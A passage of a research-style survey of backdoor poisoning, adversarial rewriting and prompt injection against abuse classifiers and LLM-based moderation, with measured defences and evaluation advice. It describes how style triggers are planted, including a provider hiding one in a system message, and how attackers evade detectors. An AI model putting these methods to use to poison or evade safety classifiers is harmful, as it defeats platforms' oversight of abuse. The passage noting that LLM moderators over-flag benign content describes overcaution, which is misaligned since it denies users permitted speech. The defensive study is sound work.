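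Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to add a planted message to its answers whenever a request came in a certain style. When 20% of the 500 training texts were poisoned, five of the six styles triggered the message only 1.5% to 11% of the time. The small number of poisoned texts, about 100, may explain this failure better than the styles do. Changing the training objective raised the rate for one of these five styles to 94%, but an attacker who can only supply data can't make that change.

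The same study also describes an attack that involves no training data, in which a dishonest provider of a ready-made model hides a rule about style in the model's system message. Operators are exposed to this attack when they take both the model and its configuration from a provider they don't know. On AG News, a hidden rule about Shakespearean style produced the target label 99% of the time on average across seven LLMs.

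### Finding the poison and undoing it

Most of the defences available in 2023 look for something odd in individual words. BKI removes training texts that contain words with an unusually large influence on the classifier. ONION deletes words from an incoming text if it reads more naturally without them. RAP and STRIP alter an incoming text and flag it if the classifier's output hardly changes. Wencong You and colleagues tested all four, along with CUBE and their own defence, REACT, against an attack that poisoned 1% of the training data with texts in Biblical style.

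| Defence | Film reviews | HSOL | ToxiGen | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| BKI | 55.6% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| ONION | 97.6% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| RAP | 95.1% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| STRIP | 96.1% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| CUBE | 55.5% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 17.6% |
| REACT | 50.7% | 4.8% | 25.8% | 37.7% |

The four word-based defences had almost no effect, except that BKI cut the attack's success rate on film reviews from 96.7% to 55.6%, about as much as CUBE did. They presumably fail because a style is spread over the whole text, so removing one word leaves the rest of the style in place. CUBE doesn't depend on single words or wrong labels. It cut the attack's success rate on AG News from 99.9% to 17.6%, but it failed completely on both abuse datasets.

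The number of planted texts may explain some of this. CUBE has to find a group of texts that stands apart, and AG News contained 1,080 planted texts, while the other datasets had 58 to 72. On film reviews, the Biblical-style attack's success rate after CUBE was 55.5% with 69 planted texts, but 6% in the 2025 test with 346. A different LLM wrote the texts in 2025, so the comparison isn't exact. If the pattern holds, an attacker who plants more texts to be sure of success also makes them easier to find.

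REACT starts after the operator has discovered an attack and knows its style. The operator adds correctly labelled counter-examples in that style, such as abusive posts marked as abusive, and retrains the classifier. You et al. used eight counter-examples for every ten planted texts, or about 46 for HSOL. In the naive Bayes example, adding 46 abusive posts in the trigger style would cut the style's weight from 4.1 to 0.2.

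REACT had the best result on three of the four datasets, though CUBE did better on AG News. On HSOL, the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 4.8%, but on film reviews it fell only from 96.7% to 50.7%. About half the attacks on film reviews therefore still worked after the operator had identified the style and retrained. Accuracy on ordinary text stayed about the same. The tests didn't measure whether the retrained classifier treats harmless posts in that style fairly, which matters if some real users write that way.

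REACT can't prevent the first use of a trigger, and the operator may never notice it. Posts that pass the classifier produce no alert, so the operator depends on users to report them and on someone to see that the reported posts share a style.

Newer defences still do not reliably stop style triggers. In You and Lowd's tests, BadActs, which examines the classifier's internal activity on each incoming text, cut the attack's success rate from 99.6% to 42.7% for the whole Biblical style but only to 79.5% for the single feature. It also sometimes lowered accuracy on ordinary text by nine points. Liu and colleagues found that their attack's success rate stayed high after filtering words, clustering the training texts or further training on clean data. Comparing the suspect model with a clean reference model for the same task while the suspect model produced its answer did help, but an operator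 who had a clean model could simply use it instead.

Several defenses proposed in 2026 use the attacker's own methods. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) relies on the fact that models generally learn planted examples more easily than ordinary ones. The defender deliberately trains a model that is strongly affected by the poison, uses it to identify the planted examples, removes them and trains a new model on the rest. Identifying them may be difficult with clean-label text, where many ordinary examples are just as easy to learn. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), the defender plants a backdoor or poison of their own. Both methods are meant for LLMs that follow instructions or generate text, so an operator would still have to test them on a classifier with a style trigger.

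### Whether an attacker can get texts in

All of this assumes that the attacker's texts reach the training set. In these experiments the researchers put them there, and Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated an attack from start to finish. How realistic the assumption is depends on where the operator gets the data.

Poisoning is most plausible when the training data is scraped. You and Lowd note that people who build classifiers often scrape or download their datasets from the internet. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one common LLM training set. But a classifier's training texts also need labels. If the operator takes the labels from the source, for example by treating everything in a site's sports section as sport, anyone who can publish in that section controls both their text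 and its label. If people label the scraped texts afterwards, the attacker is limited to clean-label poison. An attacker could also work through hired labellers, though Souly and colleagues say that researchers have studied this route less.

Retraining on past posts seems the most natural route for an attacker on a social platform, because clean-label poison consists of harmless posts that break no rule. Getting enough of them selected for training is difficult. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a month and trains on a random 100,000. Each post has a 1% chance of selection, so an attacker who needs 60 texts in the training set has to publish about 6,000 in the same odd style, which may itself look like spam. The small, constant numbers in the research refer to texts that reach the training set, and the number an attacker has to post can be a hundred times larger.

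Random selection is therefore a modest protection, and an operator can weaken it unintentionally. Harmless posts that look suspicious make the strongest poison, and they are much more likely to be selected if reviewers mainly label posts that the classifier was unsure about and those posts go into the next training set.

If a platform trains directly on user reports, a group of accounts can supply false labels without needing the harder clean-label attack. If reviewers check each report first, they remove most false labels, but every rejected report still yields a correctly labelled harmless text chosen by someone outside the company. How often platforms train on such texts isn't public.

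An attacker who gets this far also has to wait for the next round of training, and may not keep the advantage for long. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors, although Liu and colleagues' emotional trigger still worked after such training. A platform that rebuilds its classifier every few months from recent posts alone would discard the planted texts with its other old data, and the attacker would have to plant them again.

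## Protecting a classifier in service

When rewritten abuse gets past a classifier, the operator usually adds correctly labeled text like the attacker's to the training data and retrains the classifier.

### Training on rewrites

This repair is called adversarial training. In its general form, the operator looks for the classifier settings $\theta$ that do best against the worst allowed rewrite of each text:

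$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y)\Big]$$

$A(x)$ is the set of allowed rewrites of $x$, and $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. If attackers only swap synonyms, a program can search much of $A(x)$. But nobody can list every faithful paraphrase of a post, so the operator has an LLM write some of them and assumes that attackers' rewrites will be similar.

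*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes how to build such a sample for a detector of malicious instructions hidden in documents. The researchers asked an LLM for three rewrites of each instruction in each of seven styles. They discarded duplicates and unusable answers, put each rewrite back into its original document, and labelled only the rewritten sentences malicious. They did this once, before training, which saves computation but means no rewrite targeted the improved detector.

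The formula gives every rewrite the original's label, but LLMs often soften abuse when rewriting it. If an operator labels softened insults as abuse, the classifier learns to flag mild criticism, so someone has to read at least a sample of the rewrites. Polished wording is also a problem because real hateful posts are often fragmentary and unpunctuated. *ToxiGAN* argues that generated text with these features is better for training a robust classifier.

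Training on paraphrased text has helped with a related task, detecting human-AI co-authorship. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) found that detectors trained only on unaltered text did much worse on paraphrases. Detectors trained on text paraphrased once remained effective on text paraphrased once or twice, and training on two rounds added little. An operator may therefore not need to anticipate every degree of rewriting, but these tests used the paraphrasing model DIPPER, and attackers can use others.

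More varied training data can help even when it contains no attacks. OpenAI reports that 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised an early moderation model's score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure that averages precision over all levels of recall.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared two kinds of adversarial training with a repair that needs no training. They trained BERT and RoBERTa to recognise toxic text, once on Wikipedia comments and once on ToxiGen's machine-written statements. They then attacked all four classifiers with word swaps, using full access to each model. One kind of adversarial training added attacked texts to the training data, one for every three clean texts. The other shifted the numbers that represent each word in the direction that most increased the classifier's error. Each table cell gives accuracy on ordinary text, then on attacked text.

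| Classifier and data | Unrepaired | Trained on attacked texts | Trained on shifted numbers | Two components removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Wikipedia | 94.9% / 0% | 88.7% / 66% | 95.0% / 43% | 94.7% / 66% |
| RoBERTa, Wikipedia | 94.5% / 0% | 83.6% / 59% | 94.9% / 69% | 93.9% / 73% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% / 0% | 82.9% / 45% | 83.2% / 35% | 81.4% / 29% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% / 0% | 86.5% / 59% | 86.9% / 39% | 85.5% / 30% |

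The zeros arise because the attacked set contains only texts that had already fooled the unrepaired classifier. Almost any change to the classifier would make it label some of them correctly, since texts altered to fool one model often don't fool another. Furniturewala and Zubiaga don't report a fresh attack on the repaired classifiers, so the table only shows how well each repair handles attacks made against the unrepaired classifier.

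Training on attacked texts did not reduce accuracy on ToxiGen but greatly reduced it on Wikipedia comments. Only 7.9% of those comments were toxic, so labelling every comment harmless would be 92.1% accurate, well above the retrained RoBERTa's 83.6%. RoBERTa must have wrongly flagged at least 9% of the harmless comments, even if it missed every toxic one. Furniturewala and Zubiaga cite earlier work in which classifiers disproportionately flagged comments about marginalised groups, so these false alarms may not have been spread evenly.

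The other kind of training kept accuracy on ordinary text but was unstable. BERT reached 43% on Wikipedia comments in its best round of training, then fell to 11% one round later. RoBERTa fell from 69% to 12% in the same way.

### Removing the parts that attacks exploit

The last column of the table gives results for a repair that Furniturewala and Zubiaga propose. BERT and RoBERTa each contain 144 attention heads, components that pass information between words. The researchers switched the heads off one at a time to find which helped the attack succeed. On Wikipedia comments, switching off a single head restored the correct label on 50.5% of attacked texts for BERT and 70.4% for RoBERTa.

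The method assumes that the classifier can do without these heads on ordinary text. The table seems to support this, with losses of under one point, but most of the Wikipedia comments were harmless. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga varied the share of toxic text, removing two heads cost RoBERTa 1.7 points of accuracy at 10% toxic and 36.9 points at 90%. If $r$ is the toxic share, $a$ the loss on toxic text and $b$ the loss on harmless text, then

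$$\text{loss}(r) = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

The two measured values give $a \approx 41$ and $b \approx -3$, so the repaired RoBERTa misses about 41 more of every 100 toxic comments. BERT misses about 21 more.

By the same calculation, the repair corrected the false alarms that the attack had caused on harmless Wikipedia comments, but it caught almost none of the abuse that had evaded detection. RoBERTa's gain on attacked texts was 87 points when 10% of them were toxic and 10 points when 90% were, which implies a gain of roughly zero on toxic texts alone. BERT's figures give the same result. The repair did better on ToxiGen, where it caught about 13% of the toxic texts that had evaded BERT and 40% of those that had evaded RoBERTa.

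Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tried the method on Llama Guard 2, a guard model with eight billion parameters. Their attack made it misclassify 80.5% of texts, and removing one head restored 37 points of accuracy on those texts. They didn't measure how removing the head affected performance on ordinary text, although the Wikipedia results suggest that this should be checked first.

### Cleaning the text before classifying it

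An operator can also clean the text before it reaches the classifier, without changing the classifier itself. This is called input normalisation, and it assumes that the attack depends on details the cleaning will remove. The simplest programs replace look-alike letters and delete invisible characters, so they leave a fluent rewrite in ordinary letters unchanged. One of the sanitisers in *Antares-Smaug* (2026) makes both of these changes and also removes repeated sentences and claims about the right answer. None of the study's three cleaning methods reduced the success of two kinds of attack labelled "floods" in the paper.

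More ambitious methods try to restore the original words. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes one that hides some of the words and has a language model fill the gaps. The method improved accuracy under TextFooler, BERT-Attack and an attack that uses misspellings. It works because a swapped-in synonym is often unlikely in its context, and the language model replaces it with a more likely word. An LLM's rewrite already consists of likely words, so there is little reason to expect the same gain.

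Restoration can even help the attacker. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains an ideal cleaner through Bayes' rule. Given a noisy text $z$, the probability that the clean text was $x_0$ is

$$p(x_0 \mid z) \propto p(x_0)\,p(z \mid x_0)$$

Harmful requests are rare in the cleaner's training data, so they have a low $p(x_0)$, and the cleaner may turn one into something more benign. If a platform classified only the cleaned version, it would pass the post and publish the original. The platform can avoid this by classifying both versions and flagging the post if either looks abusive. However, if each check wrongly flags 1% of acceptable posts, the two together could wrongly flag up to 2%.

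The measured gains from preprocessing vary widely between classifiers. In one test from *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), five classifiers correctly labelled between 39% and 78% of attacked e-mails after preprocessing.

Cleaning can also treat ordinary informal writing as an attack. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) uses an LLM to clean texts and explain its changes. In one of its published examples of a successful defence, the LLM labels "gurl" an intentional misspelling, likely meant to get past child-safety filters. Many people write "gurl" without trying to evade anything. Replacing it with "girl" does little harm, but if the platform gives an account a strike for each supposed attack, people who write in dialect or slang will get more strikes than others.

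### Simplifying claims, and an attacker who knows

Bethany and colleagues developed the cleaning method that has been tested most directly against LLM rewriting. They noticed that the rewrites that fooled fact-checkers were longer and harder to read than the original claims, so they had GPT-4o simplify each claim before checking it. They instructed the model to keep the exact meaning and remove ambiguous qualifiers.

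| Fact-checking system | Attack success without defence | With simplification | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 20.0% | 10.4% | 48% |
| ICL | 30.4% | 10.6% | 65% |
| Verifact | 40.3% | 20.8% | 49% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.0% | 58.3% | 40% |

These are large reductions for one extra LLM call per claim. But Bethany and colleagues don't report results against an attacker who adapted to the simplifier, or how simplification affects ordinary claims. Honest writers use qualifiers too, and deleting "reportedly" can make a careful statement false.

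An attacker who can query the defended system would probably regain some of the success lost to simplification, without knowing that a simplifier is there. The search stops when the system returns the wrong label, so it favours rewrites that still work after simplification. But a simplifier also makes different rewrites more alike, which reduces the benefit of repeated tries. If it turned every faithful rewrite of a claim into the same sentence, rewording would achieve nothing unless the fact-checker already got that sentence wrong. GPT-4o fell far short of this. On a standard scale where higher means easier to read, the original claims averaged 64, the successful rewrites 40 to 43, and the simplified rewrites 53 to 56.

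The defence would therefore probably remain partly effective. Running the same ten-query attack from scratch with the simplifier in place could settle the question.

### What a certificate covers

Certified robustness replaces such tests with a proof that no change of a specified kind can alter a given text's label. Bethany and colleagues name randomised smoothing as the usual technique, and one version randomly hides words.

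Suppose a classifier reads a 40-word post many times, each time seeing only four randomly chosen words, and returns the majority label. An attacker who replaces $d$ words can affect only the readings in which at least one replaced word is visible. Their share is

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{40-d}{4}}{\binom{40}{4}}$$

With two labels, the attacker can't overturn the majority if more than $\tfrac{1}{2} + \Delta$ of the readings agreed on the original. For three replaced words, $\Delta$ is 0.28, so the certificate requires 78% agreement. For six, it requires over 99%. For seven, $\Delta$ exceeds one half, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough.

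TextFooler changed about nine words in a typical news item. An LLM's paraphrase may change nearly every word, and can also add or drop words, which this proof doesn't cover. To get the guarantee, the classifier has to judge each post four words at a time, which limits its accuracy and multiplies the computation needed. The guarantee is also only that the label will stay the same. If one of the replaced words reverses the meaning, the classifier is guaranteed to keep the old label when it should change.

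### Fast models, slow models and people

Every repair to the classifier leaves gaps, so the rest of the moderation system has to catch some of what gets through. In the layered system that Kath and colleagues describe, a fast model passes doubtful cases to an LLM, and people review the hardest of them. The LLM can help the reviewers by summarising long threads, pointing to the relevant rule and drafting an explanation for the user.

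A rewrite that scores in the doubtful range goes to a more capable LLM, but one that scores well below that range does not. Kath and colleagues also warn that general-purpose LLMs are overcautious as classifiers. These models flag discussions of historical violence, medical terms and fictional weapons, so adding one may cause more false alarms.

The hypothetical platform described earlier has 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 are abusive. Its classifier catches 9,000 of those and wrongly flags 9,900 acceptable posts. Suppose senders rewrite half of the abusive posts, including 4,500 that the classifier used to catch, and 30% of those 4,500 now pass. The classifier then misses another 1,350 abusive posts, so catches fall from 9,000 to 7,650 and misses rise from 1,000 to 2,350.

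The operator might not notice that rewritten abuse is getting through, because total flags drop by only 7%, from 18,900 to 17,550, and the share of flags that are false rises from 52% to 56%. Appeals won't reveal the problem either, because people appeal only when their posts are flagged. Users may report some of the abuse, but otherwise detecting the problem requires someone to read a random sample of the posts the classifier passed.

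That sample has to be large. About one in 981 passed posts was abusive before the rewriting, and about one in 418 afterwards. In a sample of 1,000, the operator would expect one abusive post before and two after, a difference that could easily be chance. In a sample of 20,000, the expected numbers are 20 and 48, which is a clear difference, but reading that many posts roughly doubles the reviewers' work. An LLM could do the first reading, provided that it doesn't also miss the rewritten abuse.

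### Hiding scores, limiting queries and linking accounts

A platform can also make it harder to find a working rewrite. Hiding the classifier's score removes information that the most efficient searches use. Limiting submissions most hinders attacks that change one word at a time. In *Analyzing Adversarial Strategies and Countermeasures for Cyberbullying Detection*, Juarez, Abdukhamidov and colleagues attacked cyberbullying detectors with word swaps guided by the detectors' probabilities. The attacks averaged between 43 and 170 queries for tweets, depending on the detector, and between 276 and 10,226 for Instagram threads, which are far longer.

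A limit of ten tries would stop most of these attacks, but it didn't stop the LLM rewriting by Bethany and colleagues, which worked within ten. Query limits therefore protect less against rewrites of the whole text than the older research on word swaps suggests.

Some operators cannot hide their classifier's scores because anyone can query the same classifier. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, is free and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. If a forum relies on it alone, an attacker can send drafts directly to the service and read the scores. Limits on the forum's own site then offer little protection, as with an unmodified downloadable model.

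Secrecy and query limits also hinder legitimate users and researchers. A user who learns only that a post "broke the rules" can't tell which sentence to change or what to say in an appeal, but a detailed explanation would help attackers too. HateBench needed thousands of queries with visible scores, so outside researchers could not run a similar study on a platform that hides its scores and cuts off heavy users. Limits can also block legitimate developers. Thread titles on OpenAI's developer forum from 2026 include complaints that the moderation service rejected even a first request for exceeding the limit, and that it flagged the word "elimination" in a mathematics question as self-harm and violence.

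Linking accounts that belong to the same person stops an attacker from multiplying the number of tries. It also lets false alarms accumulate. Suppose a platform restricts anyone who has three flags in 100 posts. If the classifier wrongly flags a share $q$ of a person's acceptable posts, independently of one another, the chance that an innocent person is restricted is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{100}{k}q^k(1-q)^{100-k}$$

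When the false alarm rate $q$ is 1%, the chance of restriction is 8%. For someone whose dialect raises $q$ to 3%, it is 58%, about seven times as high. An operator who plans to count flags per person should therefore first measure false alarms for different groups of users. Linking by device or network adds another risk, because one household member's flags may count against the others.

### What an account has done

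Rewording a post doesn't change when the account was created or who follows it. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested how much such facts help detect bots, using 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. One model used 12 features of the text, such as its length and number of links and hashtags. Another used 24 features of the account, such as its age, followers and username.

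Katyal then used a program, not an LLM, to make the links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters in the bots' tweets match those in people's tweets. The text model's AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the account model's stayed at 0.981. In a harsher test, Katyal replaced the text features with values drawn from human accounts, and the text model's AUROC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing.

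The account model was also more accurate before any attack. At the default threshold, it wrongly flagged 3.4% of human accounts and missed 11.8% of bots, while the text model wrongly flagged 13.0% and missed 32.2%.

The comparison favours account history in several ways. The account model could not have lost accuracy, because the attack changed none of its inputs. The text model was weak, since it mostly counted surface features and did not interpret the words. People had labelled the accounts by looking at their profiles, so the labels may partly reflect the same features that the account model used. Almost half of the human accounts were verified, and a typical one had nearly 10,000 followers, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would treat an ordinary person with a new account.

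The data date from 2017 and 2018, before Twitter sold verification. A determined attacker can also buy old accounts. Katyal suggests looking for sudden changes in the behaviour of bought accounts, but didn't test this. Nor can account history identify abuse from a long-standing account that belongs to a real person. Account history makes more sense as one signal among several, especially against spam and coordinated campaigns. Kath and colleagues describe one such system, FraudSquad, which combines an LLM's representation of product reviews with the connections between them. It improved precision by 44% over earlier systems.

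LLMs that read the whole account can still be attacked through its text. In *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, Orenstein and Birman gave three small LLMs the posts and account details of 1,000 bots and 1,000 people. Rewriting the bots' tweets lowered one model's accuracy by about 35% and another's by about 10%. Across rewriting and prompt injection attacks, the two usable models caught an average of 56% of bots, down from 80%.

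Orenstein and Birman's defence uses several LLMs to vote on whether an input looks manipulated, adds protective instructions if it does, and then classifies it. Under attack, it caught 86% of bots and wrongly flagged 13% of people, the same share as before the attack. They report that the defence raised accuracy from 72.5% to 86.2%, nearly restoring the original 90%. With equal numbers of bots and people, however, their error rates imply an original accuracy of only 84%, so the recovery looks complete. The system is still unfit to act without human review because it labels so many real people as bots.

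### How to test a defended system

A sound security test begins by stating who the attacker is, what that person can see and how many queries are allowed. Let $C$ be a set of abusive texts that the system catches, and let $B$ be the query budget. The evasion rate is

$$E_B = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{one of } x'_1,\dots,x'_B \text{ passes and still does what } x \text{ did}\big]$$

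People have to judge the second condition, ideally without knowing which texts passed. The first depends on the threshold, so the test should use the one the operator uses in service. The operator should also report the false alarm rate at that threshold, with separate figures for dialects and groups of users, because a system can lower its evasion rate by flagging more text overall.

Testing a classifier with a single limit on the attacker's tries is rarely enough. A test attacker who gets ten tries and can't see the classifier's scores resembles an ordinary user, while one with unlimited tries on a downloaded copy resembles someone attacking a system built from public parts. Results from both tests are useful to an operator who doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect.

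The test should also include a control in which the attacker resubmits the original texts unchanged. LLM-based systems can label the same text differently on a second run, so an attack that stops at its first success will sometimes succeed by chance. Without a control, the operator may mistake this inconsistency for evasion.

To test a defence, attackers need to target the complete system, including any cleaning step, and start again after every repair. The defence should stay fixed during the test. *Antares-Smaug* recorded a hash of one sanitiser's code before there were any results on the attacks held out for the final test, so readers can check that the code wasn't adjusted afterwards. The paper states that another sanitiser was written with the list of attack types in mind.

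The number of texts tested also matters. If none of 100 attacked texts gets through, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. On the hypothetical platform, that would be up to 270 of the 9,000 abusive posts it now catches.

Good test results also go out of date. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and that operators who set their own thresholds may have to recalibrate them. Kath and colleagues recommend continuous testing with LLM agents that keep inventing new attacks, which operators can use for training. The agents make attacks easy to produce, but people still have to check whether the successful ones preserved the meaning of the original text.

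### Moderation services and reporting duties in December 2026

Google's Perspective, which many published tests of abuse detectors used, will run until December 31, 2026, according to the *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind it. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher limits after February and offers no help with moving to another service. Site owners on the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, are discussing general-purpose LLMs as a replacement.

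OpenAI's moderation service is still running and accepts text and images. OpenAI advises developers to use its scores as signals for their own policies rather than to block content automatically. Microsoft has replaced Azure Content Moderator with Azure AI Content Safety and will retire the older service on March 15, 2027.

Researchers can no longer repeat earlier tests against Perspective because it has closed. Exact repetition was already difficult because its scores changed over time. Kath and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which those changes were large enough to alter language models' toxicity rankings.

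The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms, except small companies, to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. Under Article 15, the report must describe any automated moderation, including its purpose, indicators of its accuracy, its possible error rate and any safeguards. The largest platforms report twice a year and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. Platforms must also tell users whether a decision against them involved automation, and can't leave complaints about such decisions entirely to automated systems.

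Article 15 gives no formula for the error rate, and whether an attack shows up depends on the formula used. On the hypothetical platform, rewriting raises the share of abusive posts missed from 10% to 23.5%, but the share of all posts that the classifier gets wrong rises only from 1.09% to 1.23%, and the share of acceptable posts wrongly flagged doesn't change. Only the first figure makes the damage obvious, and a platform can't calculate it without looking for abuse among the posts it passed. Similarly, the breakdown by language can show that a classifier does worse in Maltese than in English, but not that it does worse on one dialect of English than another.
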